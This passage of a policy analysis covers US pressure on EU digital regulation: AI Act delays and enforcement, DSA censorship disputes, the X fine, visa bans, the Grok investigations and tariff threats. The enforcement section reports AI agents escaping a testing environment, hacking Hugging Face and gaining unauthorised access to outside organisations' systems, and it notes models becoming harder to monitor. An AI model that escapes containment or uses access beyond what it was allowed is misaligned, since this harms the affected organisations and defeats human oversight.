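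Because the standards were unfinished, manufacturers could not easily prepare for inspections. The EU could have enforced the law anyway, but that would have burdened European firms as well as American ones. Airbus, Mercedes-Benz, Philips and Mistral were among the companies that asked for a postponement in July, calling EU rules unclear and overlapping.

European governments had wanted a lighter law for even longer. Csernatoni recalls that member states and industry won concessions while the EU was still negotiating the act, including the national security exemption, which a group led by France secured. The Draghi report, which criticized restrictive regulation, came out in September 2024, before Trump won the election. The parliamentary majority of 569 to 45 must also have included many members who did not want to please Trump.

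American pressure probably strengthened the case for delay that Europeans were already making. It may also have affected when the Commission changed its mind, because the standards were late throughout 2025 and their lateness alone cannot explain the shift between July and November. But the claim that Washington forced the delay goes well beyond the evidence.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and began gently. It describes technical talks with companies as its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and says that these would continue as before. The AI Office had few people to do more. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Office could also draw on a panel of 60 independent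 scientists chaired by Ó hÉigeartaigh.

The first formal requests for information followed within weeks. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to 24 August, while *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026) gives 1 September and says that more than 30 companies received them. Most of the questions concerned safety and copyright, and makers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions.

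By then the AI Office had urgent incidents to ask about. In July an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

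Regnier told reporters on 11 September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents.

The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests after finding the documents they had voluntarily handed over insufficient, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Virkkunen, the EU's digital chief, said in October that the AI Office was asking about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. In November the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the two companies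 had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission may have little power to act on the answers to these questions. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and the OpenAI agent was in a testing environment when it escaped. Some of the summer's most alarming accidents happened during such testing, which lawyers say the exemption puts out of the AI Office's reach.

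The loudest complaints about enforcement have come from Europeans who want more of it. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Axel Voss, who had fought to save the AI liability proposal, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. In November a group of civil-society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or the removal of models from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about their own models.

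The US government seems not to have publicly protested any particular step the AI Office has taken since August, although it attacked a voluntary code in 2025. The lack of protest does not necessarily mean consent. A questionnaire places little burden on a company, and the incidents made it awkward to defend the laboratories from questions, since the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were themselves supporting slower development. A large fine or a recall would test American tolerance much better.

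### Virkkunen's case for convergence

In September 2026, at a meeting of G20 innovation ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, Virkkunen told Axios that the differences between the American and European systems "are not so big when we look at it in practice." She said Europe regulates in advance, while the United States often reaches similar protections through court cases. She also pointed to hundreds of state-level rules.

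At the same meeting, Kratsios launched the Carolina Principles, which urge G20 governments not to create new AI rules or regulators. He said policymakers should not treat every emerging technology as "a first-of-its-kind policy problem".

Stan tests Virkkunen's claim against a settlement that Meta reached in August with 51 attorneys general, in which the company agreed to block teenagers from Instagram and Facebook overnight and cap their use at two hours a day. The settlement supports Virkkunen on child protection but has little to do with frontier AI. A 2025 California law is better evidence, because it requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, much as the Code of Practice does.

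Her argument has two weaknesses as a basis for diplomacy. First, courts usually act after someone has been harmed, which may be tolerable for teenagers' screen time but is a poor way to deal with a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. Second, the Trump administration has been trying to overturn state laws, including those she relied on. A company may face similar duties in California and Europe, but California cannot negotiate for the United States with Brussels or Beijing.

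Virkkunen later promised to keep seeking an international deal on AI security, rather than treat convergence as a substitute for one. She acknowledged that Washington opposed international regulation because it feared it would harm innovation.

### Goodwill and credibility

The proposal to soften the AI Act earned little visible goodwill from the United States. In March 2026, four months after the Commission published it, Andrew Puzder, the American ambassador to the EU, told a business dinner in Brussels that the "EU needs far fewer regulations, not just simpler ones" (Puzder, 2026, *Remarks by Andrew Puzder*). He called for an easing of AI hurdles and, to support his case, quoted the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, who had described the EU as "the world champion of regulation".

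In April, Puzder also warned that Europe could not join the AI economy if it overregulated, kept changing the rules and imposed huge fines, TechSpot reported. In June, a month after the provisional agreement on the Omnibus, he instead raised concerns about European plans to depend less on foreign technology, according to Dawn's *Envoy warns EU to side with US in ‘AI war’ with China* (2026).

Washington treated another simplified EU law in much the same way. In August it credited Brussels with "some positive reforms" to its environmental and human rights rules for companies, then threatened action because the reforms did not go far enough, according to *US threatens EU over its green reporting rules* (Wälde, 2026).

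The episode suggests that Brussels gained very little from Washington by delaying parts of the act, although an ambassador's job is to ask for more, and Puzder might have been harsher without the Omnibus. Brussels never offered the concession that Washington had requested in 2025, a pause in the rules for frontier models, so the episode cannot show what that would have achieved.

The delay also made EU deadlines look negotiable. The EU showed no sign of postponing them in July 2025, proposed doing so in November and eventually moved one major deadline by 16 months. Other governments may reasonably conclude that if enough powerful people object, even if most of them are European, a date in EU law can change.

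On frontier AI, however, the EU has kept its word so far. The Commission published the code over American objections, and both the duties and the power to enforce them took effect on time. For a government considering the EU as a partner on AI risk, the bigger concern is its capacity, since by September about 40 people in the AI Office's safety unit were dealing with the world's most advanced models.

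## The Digital Services Act and the charge of censorship

The US government has fought the Digital Services Act (DSA) much harder than the AI Act. Since the start of 2025, a committee of Congress has subpoenaed companies' correspondence with Brussels, the State Department has told embassies to lobby against the law and banned five Europeans from the United States, and the Justice Department has asked to join a lawsuit against the European Commission. Most of this effort is about social media posts, which have little to do with the dangers of advanced AI. But the Commission department that enforces the DSA also contains the AI Office, and in January 2026 the department used the DSA to open an investigation of an AI chatbot.

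### How a European law could restrict American speech

*The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025), a report by Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee, sets out the American case most fully. *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (February 2026) adds many internal company documents.

Critics who call the DSA censorship argue that it can restrict American speech even if no European official orders the removal of an American post. In meetings and formal questions, Commission officials tell the largest platforms what they consider to be "systemic risks", which the DSA requires platforms to reduce, and the threat of a fine gives platforms a reason to listen. Since most platforms apply the same rules to all users, a company that changes its rules to satisfy the Commission also changes what Americans can post.

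The committee adds that platforms cannot realistically apply different rules in different countries. They would have to track every user's location, which would threaten privacy, and people could avoid the stricter rules with a virtual private network, which disguises where they are.

On 21 August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, sent a warning to more than a dozen technology companies, according to *FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms* (Ridgway, Simon and colleagues, 2025). The FTC lists Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and X among the recipients. American law forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, and Ferguson argued that censoring Americans to please a foreign government might be one, because a company's customers would not expect it. *A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals,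 calls his legal theories novel.

In the letter, which the FTC published, Ferguson feared that companies would censor Americans to simplify their operations "even when the foreign government's requests do not technically require that". He thereby conceded that a restrictive global rule may be the company's choice rather than a European demand. He wanted companies to stop applying foreign rules to Americans, which means treating users differently according to where they live. The House committee considers that unworkable. If both were right, a platform could hardly obey European and American law at once.

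Reuters' *Rubio orders US diplomats to launch lobbying blitz against Europe's tech law* (2025) revealed a cable of 4 August in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio told diplomats in Europe to build opposition to the DSA. According to StratNews Global's *Rubio Directs U.S. Diplomats To Campaign Against EU Tech Law*, they were to ask for specific changes, including a narrower definition of illegal content, lower fines or none, and an end to reliance on "trusted flaggers", the approved organisations whose reports platforms must handle first. Diplomats also had to look for cases of censorship, especially any that affected Americans.

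By February 2026, when a second cable went out, the campaign had spread well beyond speech. Reuters' *US orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (2026) reports that Rubio told diplomats to lobby against foreign rules on how American companies handle people's data, partly because such rules could interfere with AI services.

### What the DSA requires

The DSA relies on other laws to define illegal content, and platforms have no general duty to search for it. A national authority's order to remove content may cover only as much territory as its purpose strictly requires. These provisions support the European claim that the law mostly enforces bans that already existed.

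The House Judiciary Committee has a point about the rules on systemic risk, which go further. The law's preamble tells the largest platforms to consider misleading information even if it is legal. The committee quotes this passage and concludes that platforms "ultimately must remove" whatever regulators consider misleading.

That conclusion is too strong. A preamble helps judges interpret a law but creates no duties of its own. A platform can also reduce a risk by labelling a post or changing what its algorithm recommends, and it must take freedom of expression into account when choosing a measure. Still, a post that the algorithm stops recommending may reach almost nobody. Commission officials have also encouraged platforms to think beyond illegal content. According to the House Judiciary Committee, officials at a closed workshop in May 2025 called illegal content "a symptom" and said that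 "a broader risk approach is needed".

### The evidence in the House reports

The committee's best evidence comes from TikTok. In 2023 the company revised its Community Guidelines, which apply worldwide, and an internal document listed DSA compliance as the "primary motivation". The new rules, which took effect in 2024, covered "misinformation that undermines public trust" and "media presented out of context", and kept "marginalizing speech" out of the feed where most users find videos. A second document says TikTok made the changes on its lawyers' advice, mainly because of the DSA.

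Part of that work may have been clerical, since the DSA requires platforms to publish the restrictions they already apply. But the House Judiciary Committee has shown that at least one large platform changed its global rules because of the DSA, and that some of the new rules covered speech legal in America. The documents do not show how many American posts were removed or lost viewers as a result.

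TikTok's conduct in Romania is evidence against the claim that platforms must treat all countries alike. After a Romanian court ruled against certain campaign videos during the 2024 presidential election, TikTok blocked them only inside Romania. The Romanian election authority insisted that the ruling also applied elsewhere, but TikTok appears to have refused to extend the block.

The same election also produced evidence for the committee. A Romanian fact-checking group, Funky Citizens, reported at least 334 videos to TikTok and copied in Commission officials. TikTok removed at least 153 of them worldwide for breaking its own rules, and blocked others locally. So a European complaint can lead to global removal if the platform's rules already forbid the post. This is why the committee cares so much about who influences those rules. Some of these videos would presumably have broken TikTok's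 rules even without the DSA.

The committee cites a few examples of Commission officials taking an interest in American speech itself. In late 2022 they pressed platforms about an American documentary on vaccines, and YouTube replied that it had removed the film for violating its policies. This is the clearest case of an American work being removed after European pressure. But it happened under a voluntary code on disinformation, before the DSA's duties applied, so it is better evidence against the officials than against the law.

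The most famous example is a letter of August 2024 from Thierry Breton, then the commissioner in charge of the DSA, to Elon Musk, the owner of X. Musk was about to interview Donald Trump live, and Breton warned him about "spillovers" into the EU and said the Commission would not hesitate to "make full use of" its toolbox. The interview went ahead. Breton's colleagues said he had not cleared the letter with them, and he resigned the next month under pressure from von der Leyen. Whatever the letter's legal effect, a European regulator had threatened an American company hours before it broadcast an interview with an American presidential candidate, and Republicans have understandably resented it ever since.

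The 2025 report's other examples are weaker. A Polish institute reported a TikTok post that said electric cars were neither ecological nor economical. In June 2023, two months before the DSA applied to X, French police asked the platform to remove an American account's joke about immigration. German authorities objected to a post about deporting criminals. House Judiciary Democrats' *Debunking Republicans’ Misleading Report on the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)* points out that TikTok refused the Polish request and that only one of the posts cited seems to have been removed.

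The report's charge of discrimination is also careless. It claims that Booking.com is the only European service, pornography sites aside, under the DSA's strictest rules, but the Commission put the German fashion retailer Zalando on its first list of such services in April 2023. The committee's own count of 13 American services out of 17 leaves four others, enough to include Zalando alongside Booking.com, TikTok and AliExpress.

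The documents are reasonable evidence that the DSA has some effect on speech in America through companies' global rules, but they do not support the committee's larger claim that Brussels controls online debate worldwide. The companies sometimes refused European requests, and the FTC acknowledges in its letter that companies may go further than those requests require.

### The €120 million fine on X

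The European Commission fined X on 5 December 2025, its first fine under the DSA. It said in its announcement that X had broken three transparency rules. The US House Judiciary Committee lists the fine for each violation and rebuts the decision at length.

| Part of the decision | Fine | The Commission's objection | The House committee's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue checkmarks | €45 million | Anyone could buy a mark that used to show that Twitter had verified an account | X announced the change, and the press covered it widely |
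| Advertising archive | €35 million | Users could not search it properly, and results came only as a spreadsheet | Researchers know how to use spreadsheets |
| Data for researchers | €40 million | X refused or restricted access to public data | The Commission wants data from outside the EU and access for researchers based elsewhere |

None of the three findings required X to remove a post. On checkmarks, *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025), a notice from the Polish regulator UKE, explains that the DSA does not require platforms to verify users but forbids them to suggest falsely that they have. The committee mocks the Commission for using a verified "Donald Duck" account as an example, since nobody would believe that the duck had joined X, but a false checkmark on an account imitating a bank could do real harm. Regulators were worried about scams, according to Cook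 and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

The dispute over researchers' access to posts concerns speech more directly. Access lets outsiders study how falsehoods or hatred spread, and the committee fears that they will use their findings to demand removals. Defenders see it as a check on the platform. The digital rights network EDRi, in *EU stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X* (2025), presents the fine as proof that the EU can hold platforms accountable for misleading users.

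The committee also complains that X must "hand over American data" because of a European law. The decision does reach beyond Europe, because the Commission held that a study of risks in the EU may need material from other countries, and that researchers need not be based in Europe. But this part of the DSA covers publicly accessible data, such as posts, and not users' private messages.

Critics who consider the fine a pretext point mainly to the events that preceded it. X left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation in May 2023, and Breton told it publicly that it could run but not hide. Two months after the DSA began to apply to X, the Commission asked the company about relying on Community Notes, which users write to correct posts, instead of professional fact-checkers. *Can't Run; Can't Hide* (Price, 2026), testimony by a lawyer for a conservative legal group, treats the fine as punishment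 of an American company and part of a wider censorship project.

The suspicion has some basis, since the investigation that led to the fine also covered illegal content and the manipulation of information. In December 2025 the Commission fined X only for the conduct easiest to separate from opinion and left those harder questions about speech open. That may have been legally prudent, but it allowed the two sides to describe the same case differently, because Europeans were talking about the decision and Americans about the investigation.

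Rubio called the fine against X an attack on all American technology platforms and on the American people. France's government supported the decision, and its Foreign Ministry described compliance with the DSA as obligatory in *European commission fine against X* (2025).

The committee said that the Commission was also threatening to ban X from Europe. Such a ban would be difficult to obtain, because the DSA allows a temporary block only through a national court, as a last resort, and only if the continuing offence involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety. A misleading checkmark is very unlikely to meet that test. In July 2026 the Commission instead accepted X's proposed measures to correct its breaches, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026).

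X has nevertheless asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Among other things, it says its lawyers had five days to examine more than 3,800 confidential documents, on computers that did not work. If the judges accepted that complaint, they could cancel the fine without ruling on censorship.

On 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had applied to support X in the case. As a government outside the EU, the United States must first convince the court that it has an interest in the result. AFP's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (2026) reports that the Commission was ready to fight the case. Cook and Chan note that Musk attended Trump's state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, that same evening.

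### The visa bans

Rubio had threatened in May 2025 to refuse visas to foreigners who "censor" Americans, and had suggested that this could include officials who regulate American technology companies. Tech Policy Press' *How US officials are pressuring Europe over its platform regulations* counted immigration threats among the administration's most aggressive moves that summer. On 23 December, less than three weeks after the fine on X, he carried out the threat. He accused five Europeans of organised efforts to make American platforms suppress American opinions, and the State Department barred them from the country:

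- Thierry Breton, the former commissioner. Sarah Rogers, the State Department official who named the five, called him the mastermind of the DSA and cited his letter to Musk.
- Imran Ahmed, the British head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had urged platforms to remove prominent opponents of vaccines.
- Clare Melford, the British head of the Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites so that advertisers can avoid those it considers unreliable.
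- Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon, who lead HateAid, a German organisation that helps victims of online abuse and acts as a trusted flagger under the DSA.

The legal basis was a provision of American immigration law that lets the secretary of state exclude people whose presence could have serious consequences for foreign policy, without evidence of a crime. Only Breton had ever had the power to enforce the DSA, and he had left office 15 months earlier. The four campaigners could report posts, publish research or pressure advertisers, but they could not fine a company.

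The French president, Emmanuel Macron, condemned the travel bans as intimidation aimed at Europe's digital sovereignty. The Commission asked Washington for an explanation and said it would, if necessary, respond quickly and decisively to defend its right to make its own rules. Breton asked whether McCarthy's witch hunt was back and said that 90 per cent of the European Parliament had voted for the DSA. Parliament had passed it by 539 votes to 54, with support from several right-wing parties. EDRi (2026) described the bans as part of a broader threat to democratic rule in Europe.

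Ahmed had the most to lose because he is a permanent resident of the United States and lives there with his American wife and child. He sued, arguing that the government was punishing him for what he had said. On 25 December a federal judge in New York, Vernon Broderick, forbade officials to arrest or detain him while the court considered his case. The order did not settle whether the ban was lawful, and it did not help the four people outside the country.

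The bans are hard to defend as a response to censorship. The administration objected to European officials using state power to punish people for their speech, but it barred four campaigners from the country largely for what they had said. Breton's case is more debatable, because he had written to Musk as a public official, and a government may decide not to admit someone who threatened one of its companies over an interview. But the State Department also held him responsible for a law that an elected parliament and the member states had passed.

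### The Grok investigations

Within days of the bans, the DSA dispute spread to AI. In late December 2025 users of X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, including children, and Grok published the results on the platform. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, whose head Washington had just tried to exclude from the United States, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, around 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

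X first limited the feature to paying customers and then, in mid-January, stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also blocked the generation of some images, but only in countries where those images are illegal. X therefore combined a global rule with local ones, much as TikTok did in Romania.

The Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok. On 26 January 2026 it opened formal proceedings to determine whether X, before adding Grok's features to the platform, had assessed and reduced their risks, including the spread of illegal sexual images. It also extended its earlier investigation of X to the company's decision to use a Grok-based system to choose which posts people see.

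The DSA is not a law about AI models, and a standalone chatbot does not fit easily into it. Grok came under it because X, a large platform, had built the chatbot in and let it post there. The owner of such a platform must assess a new feature before release if it is likely to have a critical effect on systemic risk. The AI Act takes a similar approach to the most powerful models. Their developers must look for dangers in advance, and officials can check whether they did. xAI, the Musk company that makes Grok, had already signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, but that chapter focuses on catastrophic risks, not fake nude pictures.

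Other authorities acted under different laws. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation in January. In February French police searched X's Paris office as part of a criminal investigation that included Grok, and Ireland's data protection authority began examining how X had used people's personal data. EU lawmakers responded with the Digital Omnibus's ban on AI that creates such images.

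Opening a DSA case does not prove that the company broke the law, and the Commission has no fixed deadline for finishing one. In the first case against X, the Commission took almost two years to issue a fine. A decision on Grok would matter more for AI than the December 2025 fine, because the Commission would have to decide how thoroughly a company should test a generative feature before millions of people can use it.

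Europe and America disagree less about sexual images than the wider dispute suggests. Few American politicians would defend Grok's sexual images of children as free speech. California's attorney general also investigated xAI in January 2026, and in 2025 Trump signed a federal law that makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including those made with AI.

Agreement will be harder to reach on other AI output. In March 2024 the Commission used the DSA to ask TikTok how it prevented AI-generated content from misleading people, and TikTok replied that it planned "large scale moderation" of such material. The House Judiciary Committee treats this exchange as another example of censorship and complains that the Commission sees AI-generated content as a threat and ignores its potential to help people express themselves.

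Critics could make the same argument against the AI Act's safety rules. One of the four dangers in the Code of Practice is harmful manipulation, and to test a model for it, someone has to judge when persuasion becomes harmful. An evaluator in Brussels might consider this a technical question, but an American congressman could easily see it as a European official deciding which arguments an American model may make. Tests for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks are much less open to that charge, which makes them a better subject for transatlantic cooperation.

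### The people who enforce the law

The visa bans made enforcing EU law a personal risk for officials. An official barred from the United States has few remedies, whereas a company can appeal against a fine and a government can negotiate over a tariff. This matters for AI because the leading American laboratories and their safety staff are mostly in California. A ban would make an AI Office expert less useful to the office, whereas Breton had already left public life when Rubio banned him.

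The administration banned a former commissioner rather than a serving one, which limited the harm to diplomacy. Virkkunen, who was the EU's digital chief when the Commission fined X, still travelled to North Carolina for the G20 meeting in September 2026. The bans have not kept other senior Europeans out of the country, and there is no good evidence that they stopped any particular meeting about AI risk.

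Officials below her rank have less protection. The House Judiciary Committee named the head of the Commission's DSA enforcement unit and quoted what he told platforms in a closed meeting, using notes that one of the companies had to hand over. A careful official might now say less to American companies or avoid putting advice in writing.

The companies also have reason to be careful. In November 2025 the committee subpoenaed OpenAI for its communications with foreign governments about content moderation. The subpoena did not cover everything the company might tell the AI Office about a dangerous model, but the boundary between moderating content and making a model safe is unclear. If a candid message could end up in a congressional report, a laboratory's lawyers may prefer to tell Brussels only what the law requires.

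## Tariff threats and trade investigations over EU digital rules

A tariff affects every European company that exports the goods it covers, including many that have nothing to do with technology, whereas the visa bans affected five people. Between February 2025 and December 2026 the Trump administration repeatedly threatened tariffs over European digital laws, fines and taxes, but it seems never to have imposed one for that stated reason. However, it kept high tariffs on European steel and offered to lower them if Brussels softened its rules.

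| Date | European measure at issue | American threat or demand | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Digital taxes, fines, the DSA and the DMA | Tariffs and other responses | No tariff on these grounds |
| August 2025 | Digital taxes and rules for platforms | Extra tariffs and limits on chip exports | Neither followed |
| September 2025 | A €2.95 billion antitrust fine on Google | Retaliatory tariffs | None followed |
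| November 2025 | The DMA and similar rules | No cut in steel tariffs without softer enforcement | Steel tariffs stayed high |
| December 2025 | Lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives | Fees or restrictions on European service companies | Neither followed |
| June 2026 | Digital services taxes | 100% tariffs, first on French wine, then on countries planning new taxes | Apparently none |
| July 2026 | An €890 million DMA fine on Google | A Section 301 investigation and tariffs | Apparently no formal opening |
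| October 2026 | Enforcement of the DMA | No cut in steel tariffs | Steel tariffs stayed high |

### From the memorandum to Turnberry

Trump signed a memorandum against foreign fines and digital taxes on 21 February 2025, ten days after Vance's speech in Paris. Its title referred to "overseas extortion", and Trump said in it that he would consider responding with tariffs. He told the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) to decide whether to reopen investigations of digital services taxes in France, Austria, Italy, Spain, Turkey and Britain. He also wanted to know whether EU or British policies pushed American companies towards censorship. The White House said in a fact sheet that the DSA and the DMA would face scrutiny.

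The much larger tariffs Trump announced that April were mainly about America's trade deficit. When he paused most of them for 90 days, the EU prepared for the talks to fail, and Euronews listed action against American technology companies among the EU's options.

Instead, von der Leyen and Trump reached a deal at his golf resort in Turnberry, Scotland, in July, and the two sides set it out in a joint statement on 21 August. The United States would cap tariffs on most European goods at 15 per cent. The EU would drop its tariffs on American industrial goods, and said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips. It also planned to match American security requirements to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern", mainly China. That plan is sensible for an American ally, but it complicates any hope that Europe will mediate with Beijing.

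In their statement on the Turnberry agreement, the EU and the US committed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" and not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. The EU also confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which would make large content companies pay telecoms operators for the traffic they generate. The statement does not mention the DSA, the DMA or the AI Act.

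According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Squares Off With Brussels Over Its Digital Rulebook*, a Commission spokesman later said that the EU's digital rules had never been part of the trade discussions. That is fair if he meant that the EU had not agreed to change existing laws. But the Commission had agreed to address digital barriers without saying what they were, and American officials could easily argue that the DMA was one.

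Four days after the joint statement, Trump threatened to impose "substantial" extra tariffs on countries that kept digital taxes or digital market rules, and to restrict exports of American chips to them. According to Euronews, this alarmed Brussels more than earlier threats, which officials had taken for negotiating tactics, because the negotiation was now over. If Trump had carried out the threat, he would also have withheld the AI chips that the EU had just said it would buy.

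He complained that such laws and taxes "give a complete pass to China's largest Tech Companies" (quoted in ITIF 2026). This is wrong about the EU, where the DMA and the strictest DSA duties also apply to large Chinese companies.

In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion under ordinary competition law for favouring its own advertising technology, and Trump threatened tariffs again. Press reports said the fine came several days late because Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, had objected to it while he was trying to secure lower American car tariffs. If so, American pressure delayed the fine but did not prevent it.

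### Steel in exchange for softer rules

Since June 2025 the United States had charged a 50 per cent tariff on European steel and aluminium under a national security law. At Turnberry the two sides had agreed only to consider quotas with lower rates, so Europeans still wanted tariff relief that Washington could offer.

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer visited Brussels on 24 November 2025. Lutnick said the United States could reduce its steel tariffs, but only if the EU softened enforcement of its digital rules, according to Corlin's *US to cut steel tariffs only if EU agrees* (2025). Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, answered that "the European digital rulebook is not up for negotiation", as Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025) reports.

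Brussels saw the link between steel and digital rules as a breach of the Turnberry truce, according to the law firm Steptoe in *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations*. The joint statement did not promise lower steel tariffs, so Washington broke no written commitment by withholding them. But the Europeans had made concessions to get the deal and now faced another demand.

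Other EU officials were less firm than Ribera. Four days after the meeting, Thomas reported in *EU To Dilute Digital Act Despite Tough Words* that officials expected the Commission to keep trying to calm American concerns about the DMA and the DSA.

On 16 December Greer shifted his focus from European goods to services. He wrote that the United States would have to use "every tool at its disposal" if the EU and its members kept restricting American service companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump administration takes aim at EU over treatment of US tech giants* (2025). USTR added that American law permitted fees or restrictions on foreign services, and named companies that might be affected. Bloomberg's *US Threatens to Strike Back Against EU Firms for Digital Tax* lists Accenture, Siemens and Spotify. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* adds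 DHL, SAP, Amadeus, Capgemini, Publicis and Mistral.

Most of these are large, established companies that sell software, consulting, advertising or delivery. Mistral, a young French company, is the best-known European developer of general-purpose AI models. It had no obvious part in the dispute, since it does not collect digital taxes or benefit much from fines on X. Restricting it would have harmed one of Europe's few sources of expertise in building advanced models, and so reduced what the EU could offer as a partner on AI risk.

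### Section 301 after the Supreme Court ruling

An anonymous source told Accounting Today that Washington was preparing an investigation under Section 301. A president cannot complete one with a social media post, because the law requires several steps:

1. USTR decides to investigate, either on its own initiative or because a company or group has petitioned it. It takes advice from a committee of government departments, publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and requests consultations with the foreign government.
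2. The public submits written comments, and USTR normally holds a hearing.
3. USTR decides whether the foreign practice is unjustifiable, unreasonable or discriminatory, and whether it burdens American commerce. It usually has 12 months.
4. If the answer is yes, USTR proposes a response, which may be a tariff or a fee or restriction on services. It takes comments on the proposal before acting.

US retaliation can target industries unrelated to the dispute. In the best-known digital case, USTR investigated France's digital services tax in 2019 and then announced 25 per cent tariffs on French cosmetics and handbags. It suspended the tariffs before collecting any, to allow time for international tax negotiations that ITIF says have yet to produce results.

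Trump imposed most of his 2025 tariffs, including the 15 per cent rate on European goods, under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law on national emergencies, avoiding the delay of an investigation. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act does not authorise tariffs. USTR then indicated that it would use Section 301 investigations to deal with many of the same issues, according to the law firm Thompson Hine in *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigations* (2026).

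Trump filled the gap with a 10 per cent surcharge on nearly all imports, according to Dorsey, another law firm. By law, the surcharge can last only 150 days unless Congress extends it. USTR meanwhile investigated 59 countries and the EU for failing to keep out goods made with forced labour. On 24 July, as the surcharge was about to expire, USTR replaced it with Section 301 tariffs of 10 to 12.5 per cent on dozens of economies, Feng reports. A determined administration can therefore take a Section 301 case from investigation to tariffs in less than five months.

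A parallel investigation of excess industrial capacity took longer. USTR requested consultations with 16 economies, including the EU, in March 2026 and scheduled hearings starting on 5 May. It announced its findings on 25 November and set a hearing on the proposed tariffs for 25 January 2027.

The ruling therefore made Trump's digital threats slower to carry out, but he could still act on them. Section 301 tariffs have no maximum rate and rest on firmer legal ground than the emergency tariffs did. The ruling did not affect the steel duties, which depend on a different law. After February 2026, steel was the only area where Washington could apply pressure by acting, or refusing to act, without a new procedure.

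### The Google fine and the announced investigation

In April 2026 Greer said that his government was talking to the Commission about the DMA, "I would say, really for the first time ever", according to ITIF. However, Newsquawk's *USTR Greer says they expect to use section 301 on digital issues* (2026) reported on 22 April that he expected to use Section 301 on digital matters if necessary, and would discuss digital taxes with Europeans later that week. The Commission was now discussing a law that Ribera had declared closed to negotiation, though this did not mean it had agreed to change the law.

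The tax dispute came first. In mid-June, just before the G7 summit, Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on French wine and champagne unless France dropped its digital services tax, according to Feng. Later that month he threatened the same rate on imports from any EU country planning a new digital services tax, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. China Daily reported the European response under the headline *EU stands firm despite new US tariff threats* (2026). In June the EU also joined Pax Silica, the American-led pact on AI supply chains, so the dispute did not stop the two sides from working together on AI hardware.

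Twenty-five members of Congress wrote to Trump on 21 July to ask for trade investigations of EU digital policy, according to *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* (Foo, 2026). They wanted a Section 301 case against both the DMA and the DSA (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*).

Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million for breaking the DMA in two ways. Feng explains that Google placed its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports services above rivals' in search results. Google also restricted app developers from telling users about cheaper offers outside its Play store. The company had 60 days to comply or face further fines.

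Greer responded the same day in USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026). He also objected to two other recent DMA actions on Google's Android system and search engine, which he called "a de facto forced technology transfer". He said the United States was trying to resolve its concerns through dialogue, "but a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire".

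On 24 July Trump wrote that America was not a "PIGGYBANK" for Europe and that his post should serve as notice of an immediate investigation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). He expected to impose substantial tariffs as soon as possible. The piggy bank comparison describes EU fines poorly, because the money goes into the EU budget but reduces what member states have to pay in, so the Commission has no more to spend after a large fine.

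USTR does not appear to have formally opened the investigation. It opens such cases publicly. For one that summer about drug prices in Germany, it published a notice, requested consultations with Berlin, asked for comments by 10 August and set a hearing for 22 September. It seems to have taken no similar steps over the EU's digital rules. Even ITIF, which applauded Trump's post in *Trump Administration Is Right to Use Section 301* (2026), wrote that the administration "plans to initiate" a case.

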